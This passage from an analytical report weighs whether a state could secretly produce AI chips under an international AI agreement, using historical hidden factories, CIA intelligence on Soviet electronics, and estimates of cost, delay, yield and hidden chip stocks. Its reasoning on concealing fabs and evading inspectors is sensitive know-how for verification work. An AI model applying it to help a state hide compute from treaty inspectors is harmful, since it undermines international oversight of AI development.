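| Yongchuan, Sichuan | chip research | a branch in Wuxi, which became part of the chipmaker Huajing in 1989 |
| Qin'an, Gansu | integrated circuits | a branch in Shaoxing, which became the chipmaker Huayue |
| Lintong, Shaanxi | chips and computers for rockets | Shenzhen, where a related factory helped found the company now called ZTE |

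Wuxi and Shaoxing are near Shanghai, and Shenzhen borders Hong Kong. Zhenhua, the firm that grew out of Base 083, comprised more than twenty companies when it joined an early electronics zone in Shenzhen, according to Shenzhen Noted's *SZ8X80107//The_Myriad_Transformations//Cut and Pastiche* (2019). Kendall writes that the factories left behind in Guizhou were all struggling by the 1990s and that most went bankrupt. In the early 2010s only one Third Front factory was still operating in Kaili.

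The moves are good evidence that remote sites were a commercial handicap, but it is hard to tell from them how large the handicap was, because military orders also fell in the 1980s and many state factories in ordinary cities went bankrupt in the following decade. A government that wanted secret chips would not care whether the fab made a profit, but it would still need engineers willing to live near the site for years with their families.

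### An unfinished cavern at Fuling

The 816 plant, near Fuling on the Wu River, was the Third Front's most ambitious underground project. In 1967 the army began work on a reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons and a chemical plant to extract it. More than 60,000 soldiers worked there in all. They dug for about eight years and created more than 100,000 m² of floor space, twice as much as the large reference fab would need. The tallest cavern was nearly 80 m high. They removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of rubble, compared with an estimated 1.16 million for the large fab.

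The plant never produced plutonium. China cancelled it in 1984, with construction about 85% complete and some 60% of the equipment installed. China had started building a replacement on the surface in 1969, in a valley near Guangyuan, because the cavern was taking too long. The new plant's reactor was running about four years later.

Eight years is a pessimistic guide to construction today, because the soldiers had simple equipment and worked through the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. Four modern crews might dig the large fab's caverns in little more than a year. However, the 816 plant shows that a state can lose interest in an underground factory before it opens. Caverns are useless until the machines inside them work, and the same money could often buy a working plant above ground much sooner.

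China declassified the 816 plant in 2002, nearly two decades after it had lost its military purpose, and tourists can now visit it. American analysts identified some of the larger Third Front sites in satellite images, including the plutonium plant near Guangyuan. But a transistor workshop in a side valley had no reactor or cooling system for them to recognise.

### Soviet chip and plutonium cities

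Zelenograd, about 37 km from central Moscow, was the main centre of Soviet microelectronics. The authorities kept foreigners out and hid the work in a normal-looking city rather than inside a mountain. The city was partly inspired by Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring and fled the United States in 1950. Asia Times (2022) reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up their proposal for a centre to help the country catch up with American electronics.

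Sarant lived in the Soviet Union under the name Filipp Staros. His real identity became public only in 1983, four years after his death, when Mark Kuchment, a Soviet émigré at Harvard, worked it out from the recollections of other émigrés.

Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia, is a better precedent for underground industry. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors there, inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River. The first started in 1958 and the last shut down in 2010. Soviet maps left the city out, and its postal name, Krasnoyarsk-26, made it sound like a district of Krasnoyarsk, a city more than 50 km away. Even so, American intelligence had identified a nuclear site there by the early 1960s.

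Each reactor produced more than a hundred times as much heat as the small reference fab would. Two of the three pumped river water through the core and back into the Yenisei. The reactors show that an underground plant with a big enough river can get rid of far more heat than either reference fab would produce, and that a complex industrial site can work underground for decades. Cost mattered little to the Soviet government, which wanted reactors that could survive a nuclear war.

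### What the CIA learned about Soviet electronics

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned a lot from people who had worked inside Soviet plants. The Soviet Union had taken German specialists to its factories and institutes after the war, and Western intelligence services questioned many of them when they returned home. One declassified report on Institute 160 near Moscow, which developed and made high-frequency vacuum tubes, covers wages, working conditions and the rules that stopped employees from leaving.

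A related CIA report shows how a testing site can reveal another plant's output. A Leningrad factory made klystrons, vacuum tubes used in radar, and at first sent all of them to Institute 160 for testing. Anyone who knew how many arrived, about 100 a month, knew the factory's whole output. After 1949 the institute received only 50 to 60 a month because it had sent the factory testing equipment, so the count no longer showed how many klystrons the factory made. Similarly, an informant at a secret packaging site could work out a hidden fab's output by counting dies, but only if that site received all of them.

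Purchases of foreign equipment were another clue. In *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe*, the CIA expected Poland to make the most marked progress in integrated circuits because it was finishing the installation of French machines. Hungary was working hard on ion implantation, but the agency had seen no evidence that Hungary could make chips that way.

The same assessment estimated that the Soviet Union made 45 million integrated circuits in 1972 and called their average quality "suspect". It concluded that communist countries had not significantly narrowed the American lead. Another CIA report found that Soviet computer makers could not get enough integrated circuits. Shortages help check production estimates, because a factory that exaggerates its output to Moscow cannot hide the missing chips from its customers.

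According to the CIA, Soviet scientists who worked in the United States often expressed amazement at the quality of the instruments that American laboratories used routinely. The agency took these remarks as a sign that Soviet factories made mostly older types of instruments. It also reported that the Soviet Union did not mass-produce extremely fast integrated circuits.

Captured hardware was easier to examine but could be misleading. In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in a MiG-25 fighter, and American specialists found vacuum tubes in its electronics. The tubes dated from the aircraft's design in the early 1960s, so they were poor evidence of what Zelenograd could make by 1976. A verifier who examined an old chip from a secret data centre could similarly underestimate a fab that had since improved.

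In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet programme to acquire Western technology. The documents listed the technology the Soviet Union wanted, and so revealed its weaknesses more clearly than overhead photographs of its factories could.

By March 1985 the CIA was confident enough to subtitle its report *Soviet Computer Technology* "Little Prospect for Catching Up". It blamed the lag on several features of the planned economy. Managers put production quotas ahead of quality and had little reason to risk new technology. Design institutes coordinated so poorly with factories that they sometimes had to redesign products to suit the machines available. Teams duplicated each other's work because they did not know what others were doing.

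This judgement was right, since the Soviet industry never caught up. The 45 million figure is harder to check, and a general assessment of quality would have been little help in finding one small plant. Soviet microelectronics was also a sizeable industry. In the mid-1990s, after the market had opened, the Zelenograd company Mikron alone was making 250 million chips a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley*.

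Secrecy probably contributed to the duplication and poor coordination, but the Soviet Union had both problems in industries it did not hide, too. Its lag is therefore only weak evidence that a secret fab would fall behind. A small team in one building might avoid most of these problems if the state let its engineers talk to each other.

### What carries over to a modern fab

The old chip plants tolerated conditions that would ruin advanced chips. The figures below are typical of the early 1970s, and the flaw density is only an example:

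| | Chip plant, early 1970s | Small reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer diameter | about 50 mm | 300 mm |
| Width of finest lines | about 10 µm | under 10 nm |
| Exposures per wafer | 5–7 | about 80 |
| Area of one die | 10 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Yield with 5 flaws per cm² | 61% | practically zero |

With five chip-killing flaws per square centimetre, a die of 10 mm² has half a flaw on average, so the Poisson formula gives a yield of 61%. An 800 mm² die has 40 on average, and the chance of it having none is about one in 200 million billion. A dusty workshop in a valley could therefore produce useful chips in 1972, but its success would not be evidence that the same building could house the small reference fab.

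Engineers have since solved some of the old problems. Dehumidifiers, filters and backup power would have prevented much of the trouble at Neckarelz, and ESPROS runs cleanrooms in rock today. A state cheating in peacetime would also not face the bombing of roads and railways, which did more than anything else to defeat German dispersal.

Managing scattered sites would be harder for a fab than it was for German aircraft makers, who could divide a fighter into wings, fuselage and tail and have each plant check its own parts with a gauge. A mistake in a 7 nm wafer may show up only in the finished die, and engineers raise yield through a series of small process changes. German managers found it almost impossible to coordinate design changes across hundreds of plants, so splitting wafer processing between even two or three sites could slow a fab's improvement considerably.

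The forest factories support the view that a disguised building is a better choice than a tunnel. But a wooden shed for assembling wings used little electricity and gave off no unusual exhaust, and the Allies had neither radar satellites nor daily images. Tree cover would not be enough to hide a fab drawing 10 MW. The modern equivalent would be an existing factory that already has a substation, regular tanker deliveries and a reason to run at night.

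Third Front and early Soviet plants could also rely more on domestic machines, because a chip with 10 µm lines needed only fairly simple optics. Many of those machines would not have appeared in foreign sales records. A 7 nm fab depends on a few foreign suppliers, which makes it much easier to track, at least until China makes comparable scanners.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey similarly concluded that the Allies' attacks on aircraft production should have aimed further back in the production chain, at engine plants, crankshaft forges and the few foundries that could cast certain jet engine parts. Those foundries were harder to replace than assembly sheds, and Germany had far fewer of them to hide.

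## What concealment costs in money, time and working chips

Building the small reference fab openly and above ground would cost about $1.3 billion. Building it underground or splitting the work between sites would cost more, while using an existing chip fab or research institute would cost much less. A government that wanted secret AI chips could afford any of these options. Delays would be a bigger problem than the expense, and defects in the chips would probably be the biggest.

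### The price of each hiding place

Two new immersion scanners cost about $65 million each. With two simpler scanners at $20 million to $25 million each, and 146 other tools at an average of $5 million, the equipment would cost about $900 million. The building and utilities would add perhaps $400 million, or about $4,400 per cubic metre of building. The true total could be between $0.9 billion and $2 billion. As a check, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab as a $12 billion project for 20,000 wafers a month, which is $600 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. The small fab would cost about twice as much per thousand because many of its machines would often be idle.

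Putting the small fab in a cavern would add only 4 to 23% to its cost, because a modern fab is already so expensive above ground. In good rock, excavation with bolts and sprayed concrete costs roughly $100 to $600 per cubic metre, so removing the 161,000 cubic metres needed would cost $16 million to $97 million. Waterproofing, drains, air shafts and escape tunnels could bring the total extra cost to between $50 million and $300 million. Messerschmitt's underground plant cost at least eight times as much per square metre as its forest plant, but the forest plant consisted of wooden sheds, which are far cheaper to build than a fab.

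Using a declared mature-node fab would cost much less than building a new one, because the state would only have to add a few dozen tools and develop the process. In the worst case, the secret line would displace 4,000 declared wafers a month, which at about $2,500 each would mean $120 million a year in lost sales. A display plant would save little on construction, since the state would still need all 150 tools and a new cleanroom inside the old one. The state might also have to keep an unprofitable business going. A plant that lost 10% on $1 billion in sales would cost it $100 million a year.

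| | Building and equipping | Yearly cost of the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Open surface fab | $1.3 billion | none |
| Underground | $1.35–1.6 billion | none |
| Declared mature-node fab | $0.2–0.5 billion | up to $120 million in lost sales |
| Display plant | $1.2–1.4 billion | up to $100 million in losses |
| Research institute | $0.1–0.3 billion | most of the institute's research |
| Split after the first metal layer | $1.7–1.8 billion | a second cover to maintain |

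The split is expensive because it needs 40 more tools, including four more scanners.

These estimates assume ordinary prices. A state buying through middlemen might pay 50 to 100% more for its tools, which would add $450 million to $900 million to the price of a complete fab, more than any cavern would cost.

Even so, the chips would not be very expensive. Staff, power, materials and spare parts for the small fab might cost $120 million a year. Spreading the $1.3 billion over five years brings the total to $380 million a year, or about $1,100 for each of 350,000 working dies. Three dies, equal to one H100, would cost about $3,300 before memory and packaging. Nvidia's customers have typically paid $25,000 or more for an H100. If only a fifth as many dies worked, the same three dies would cost about $16,000, which a determined government would probably still accept.

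### How long before the chips arrive

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, China and the United States give a fair idea of normal construction times. Fab 18 in Taiwan took about 27 months from ground-breaking to volume production, the fab in Nanjing, China, about 22, and the first Arizona fab about 43. TSMC blamed part of the Arizona delay on a shortage of workers skilled at installing chipmaking equipment, and flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

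A secret project would create the same shortage by screening its recruits. If security checks limited recruitment to 15 people a month, hiring the small fab's 400 staff would take more than two years. Transferring a team from a declared fab would be faster, though their colleagues might notice. The state would also have to buy tools in small batches, and a single missing type of tool could hold up the whole line.

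The estimates below assume that the state buys tools and hires people while it prepares the site.

| Months | Site and tools ready | Making the process work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fab in China | 18–24 | 12–18 | 30–42 |
| Declared mature-node fab | 6–18 | 12–24 | 18–42 |
| Display plant | 18–36 | 18–36 | 36–72 |
| Underground | 30–42 | 18–36 | 48–78 |
| Split after the first metal layer | 24–42 | 24–42 | 48–84 |

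The middle column is the least certain. Rapidus, which is attempting a harder process but building openly, expects to need more than four years from ground-breaking to production.

### What flaws do to output

By the Poisson formula, about 45% of 800 mm² dies work at 0.1 flaws per square centimetre. At 0.3 the share falls to 9%, and at 0.5 to 2%. For the small reference fab, with its 12,000 wafers a year, this means:

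| Flaws per cm² | Working dies per year | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 350,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.2 | 155,000 | 52,000 |
| 0.3 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.5 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Each extra 0.1 flaws per square centimetre eliminates 55% of the large dies that would otherwise have worked. A well-built cavern or a separate room in a mature-node fab might add 0 to 0.05, reducing output by up to a third. A display plant might add up to 0.1 because of contamination from the cover line. Splitting the wafer processing might add 0.05 to 0.2, reducing output by between a third and four-fifths. These penalties are guesses, because nobody has measured them at 7 nm.

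Making smaller dies could keep a fab useful even if its process is bad. At 0.3 flaws per square centimetre, 30% of 400 mm² dies work, which gives about 43 per wafer. Those 43 contain as much silicon as 22 dies of about twice that size, but a wafer of the larger dies would provide only six that work.

### How fabs get better, and why a secret one would be slow

A new process starts with many flaws, and engineers need a lot of wafers to remove them one cause at a time. Suppose a new etching recipe raises yield from 20% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, engineers would need about 6,500 dies made with each recipe, or 200 wafers in total. That is a fifth of the small fab's monthly production, but less than half a percent of the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach by the end of 2025.

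A 7 nm wafer spends about 14 weeks on the line, so the small fab could complete fewer than four full rounds of trial and error a year. Engineers can learn some things sooner by running only part of the process and measuring the result, but these tests still use machine time and wafers.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this kind of learning in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They studied seven generations of memory chips and found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of a firm's cumulative output. If flaws fell at the same rate, their density would follow

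D = D₁(n/n₁)^(−0.32)

where n is the number of wafers made so far and D₁ is the density after the first n₁ wafers. Starting from 0.5 after the first 1,000 wafers, the small fab would reach 0.22 after a year, 0.16 after three years and 0.13 after five. It would need 148,000 wafers, or about 12 years of production, to reach 0.1. The large reference fab would make that many in 15 months, and a line starting 45,000 a month would do so in less than four months.

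This calculation is probably too mechanical. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), Nile Hatch and David Mowery found that chipmakers' early progress in reducing flaw densities depended on how much engineering effort they put into solving problems, as well as on how many wafers they had made. A small secret fab with excellent engineers could therefore improve faster than you would expect from its wafer count.

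A secret fab would have less help in fixing the faults that lower its yield. Toolmakers send engineers to their customers' fabs, and an engineer who has seen the same fault at five other plants may recognise it in an afternoon. A secret fab could not ask for this help without revealing what it was doing. Chipmakers also compare their own fabs. Under its "Copy Exactly" policy, Intel even matches tools, settings and layouts between plants, so that a difference in yield points to something the engineers can find and correct. A secret fab might have no sister plant to compare itself with.

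A country that already openly makes 7 nm chips has a large advantage in running a secret fab, because it can send the fab its recipes and some of its engineers. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own. A secret fab working closely with a declared one would probably learn more than that. An agreement that ended all advanced production would stop the declared fabs from learning anything new to pass on, but the state would keep what it already knew.

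### Huawei's Ascend chips as a real case

SMIC has been learning to make Huawei's AI processors while American rules restrict its access to tools and service. In early 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a lower CSIS estimate of 20% for fully functional chips made on SMIC's 7 nm process. The two figures may measure different things, because Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty cores switched off.

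An Ascend 910B or 910C die measures about 665 mm². By the Poisson formula, a 20% yield on a die of that size means 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and a 40% yield means 0.14. At those same defect densities, an 800 mm² die would have yields of 14% and 33%, respectively. Patel and colleagues' forecast for Huawei implied 15 to 28 good dies per wafer, or a yield of about 19 to 35% for a 665 mm² die.

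SMIC's reported prices are roughly consistent with this, but they are weak support. *The Fab visualizations*, a website about the chip industry, reports that SMIC charges Huawei 40 to 50% more per wafer than TSMC charges, and two to three times as much per working die. If so, SMIC's yield would be roughly half to three-quarters of TSMC's. The site gives no source for the prices.

Estimates of Huawei's total output vary much more. Patel and colleagues expected millions of chips, while the House Select Committee on the CCP cites US officials who thought Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even at two dies per chip, the officials' figure is only 400,000 dies, slightly more than the small reference fab would make at 0.1 flaws per square centimetre. If the officials were right and poor yield was the main reason, the small fab's output figures are far too high. But a shortage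 of memory could also have limited Huawei's AI chip output, as could its phones, which compete for the same wafers.

SMIC improved despite restrictions, so a secret fab might also improve. But SMIC was not hiding, so it could still buy many foreign tools and learn from paying customers. By October 2024 it had already run tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die. A secret fab running 1,000 wafers a month would find it harder to improve. For its early years, a defect density of about 0.2, which gives 52,000 H100-equivalents a year, is a more reasonable expectation than 0.1.

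### Spare parts and service

A fab's tools wear out constantly. Plasma erodes etching chamber parts, pumps clog, and a scanner's laser needs new chambers and optics. The House Select Committee says advanced tools need replacement parts, software updates, repairs and engineering support throughout their lives. It wants Congress to make clear that servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese fabs breaks export law, even if the original sale was legal.

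Patel and colleagues think that if the United States cut off every tool and service containing American technology, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. Nobody has tested this. The United States has barred its citizens from servicing restricted fabs since 2022, but SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips, partly because Dutch and Japanese companies followed looser rules. Chinese fabs have also relied on independent engineers and second-hand parts.

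The small reference fab would be easier to keep running than SMIC because its scanners would do little work. An immersion scanner's laser fires roughly 35,000 pulses to expose one wafer. At 40,000 exposures a month, the laser would fire 1.4 billion pulses a month, and a laser chamber lasts tens of billions. One new chamber every two or three years might be enough, so a small store of spares could last a decade. The fab could also take parts from its spare scanner, though it could use each part only once. Seals, pumps and electronics age even when a machine is idle, and a fault in a lens or a wafer stage could still stop production until someone found a specialist.

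China has bought enough equipment to fill many such stores. The Select Committee reports that Chinese companies spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking tools and services in 2024, and that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. A few crates of parts missing from purchases of that size would be hard to notice.

Chinese toolmakers are also reducing this dependence. Naura and AMEC make etching and deposition machines, and ACM Research, which has large operations in China, makes cleaning equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs often put a domestic tool next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, which lets the domestic toolmaker use the foreign machine as a reference. The journal American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China will be able to use domestic machines for half of its tools.

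If half of the small fab's tools were Chinese, that would be 75 tools, but mostly the ones that are easier to make. The Select Committee says Chinese suppliers still lag in most types of equipment needed for frontier chips. If the fab still relied on foreign scanners and inspection machines, a failure in one of those could stop the line no matter how many Chinese etchers it had.

### Keeping existing chips instead

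A state that wanted secret computing power could instead hide chips it already had, which would be ready to use on the first day of the agreement. Either way, it would need a hidden data centre, so building a secret fab would give it a second large facility to hide.

The supplement on covert projects to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China, estimates with 80% confidence that a well-run Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. The group also describes a version of the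 scenario in which the covert project has about 500,000.

The estimates of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents are large because the scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The same percentages of the roughly 22 million that existed at the end of 2025 would be only 22,000 to 310,000.

Evidence about today's chips supports the idea that a large stock could go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its estimate of the true total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may remain unaccounted for after investigators trace as many owners as they can. Most of these chips probably belong to many different companies, so neither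 figure means that a government has a secret cluster of that size. But Barnett concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

### When the fab would overtake the stock

Hidden chips gradually fail. *GATE (2025)*, an economic model of AI automation, assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on the graphics processors in the American supercomputer Titan, which lasted about 2.8 years on average. That rate may be too high, since many of the replacements that Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted longer. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, and careful operation might extend that.

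If a fab takes T years to reach steady output and then makes F chips a year, its chips outnumber the surviving hidden stock after

t = ln(e^(δT) + δS/F)/δ

years, where S is the size of the original stock and δ is the failure rate of both kinds of chip. The table assumes that the state starts building when the agreement begins and reaches steady output five years later.

| Hidden stock at the start (H100-equivalents) | 115,000 a year, failure rate 0.3 | 52,000 a year, failure rate 0.3 | 115,000 a year, failure rate 0.1 | 52,000 a year, failure rate 0.1 |
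|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5.4 years | 5.8 years | 6.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 500,000 | 5.9 years | 6.7 years | 7.3 years | 9.6 years |
| 1.5 million | 7.1 years | 8.6 years | 10.8 years | 15.1 years |
| 2.8 million | 8.2 years | 10.1 years | 14.1 years | 19.5 years |

With a failure rate of 0.3 a year, the small fab would overtake even the largest stock in about ten years, mainly because almost all of the stock would have failed by then. The fab's supply of working chips would stop growing once failures matched production, at about 170,000 H100-equivalents if it made 52,000 a year, or 380,000 if it made 115,000. Some of these would have to be spares. *Story of Two GPUs (2025)*, a study of failures in an American AI supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover broken processors.

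The table's figures also apply only if the state runs all its hidden chips from the first day. It could instead keep most of them switched off in dry storage, where they should last much longer. Suppose it had 500,000 chips and ran 100,000 at a time. At an annual failure rate of 0.3, it would need 30,000 replacements a year, so the other 400,000 would last about 13 years. A stock of 1.5 million would last more than 40 years, if the rest of the servers could be repaired. A stock of 200,000 would last only about three years before the number running began to fall.

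### Whether a secret fab is worth building

There is a strong case against building a secret fab if the agreement is short. Building one in a display plant or a mountain would take the state three to six years, and the first chips might arrive after the agreement had ended. The state could get far more computing power by buying chips early. The House Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies under licences that became possible in January 2026. Even at its best, the small fab would take more than three years to make that many chips, and each H200 is much faster than a 7 nm die.

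The fab is also unattractive if legal computing keeps growing. In the AI Futures Project's main scenario, governments slow AI research but keep adding chips under joint supervision. Someone on the project's side of the discussion replied that 100,000 hidden processors would give a state little strategic advantage in that world. The small fab would add less than 0.06% a year relative to 200 million legal H100-equivalents.

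The same reply says a hidden project of that size might matter under a much stricter agreement in which governments dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. By 2040, researchers working in secret might have made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else had stopped, and might be only a few years from automating AI research. Even 100,000 chips could then be among the most powerful computing resources in the world.

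A participant who favours dismantling the supply chain disagrees. He thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own EUV machines would probably bomb it. He also expects the United States and China to be too afraid of AI to try. Another participant objects that either country could still gain power by cheating, even if both thought advanced AI was dangerous. The 70% figure is a personal judgement about secret AI projects in general. A fab might be more likely to be exposed, because spies would have more people and suppliers to follow.

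Old chips become more valuable under a strict agreement. According to the Institute for Progress, companies have used each generation of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, mostly because better chips then replaced them. If nobody may make better ones, a ten-year-old H100 that still works is as useful as ever compared with what others have. A new 7 nm die also becomes more valuable, because it no longer has to compete with products from TSMC.

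A state would therefore have the most reason to build a hidden fab under a long, strict agreement that began with a thorough count of existing chips. If inspectors missed only 50,000 H100-equivalents, a fab producing even 23,000 a year would soon add substantially to the state's hidden stock. If they missed 1.5 million, the state would have little reason to risk building one for decades. So inspectors would need to watch scanners, photoresist and memory most closely in the years after a thorough initial count.
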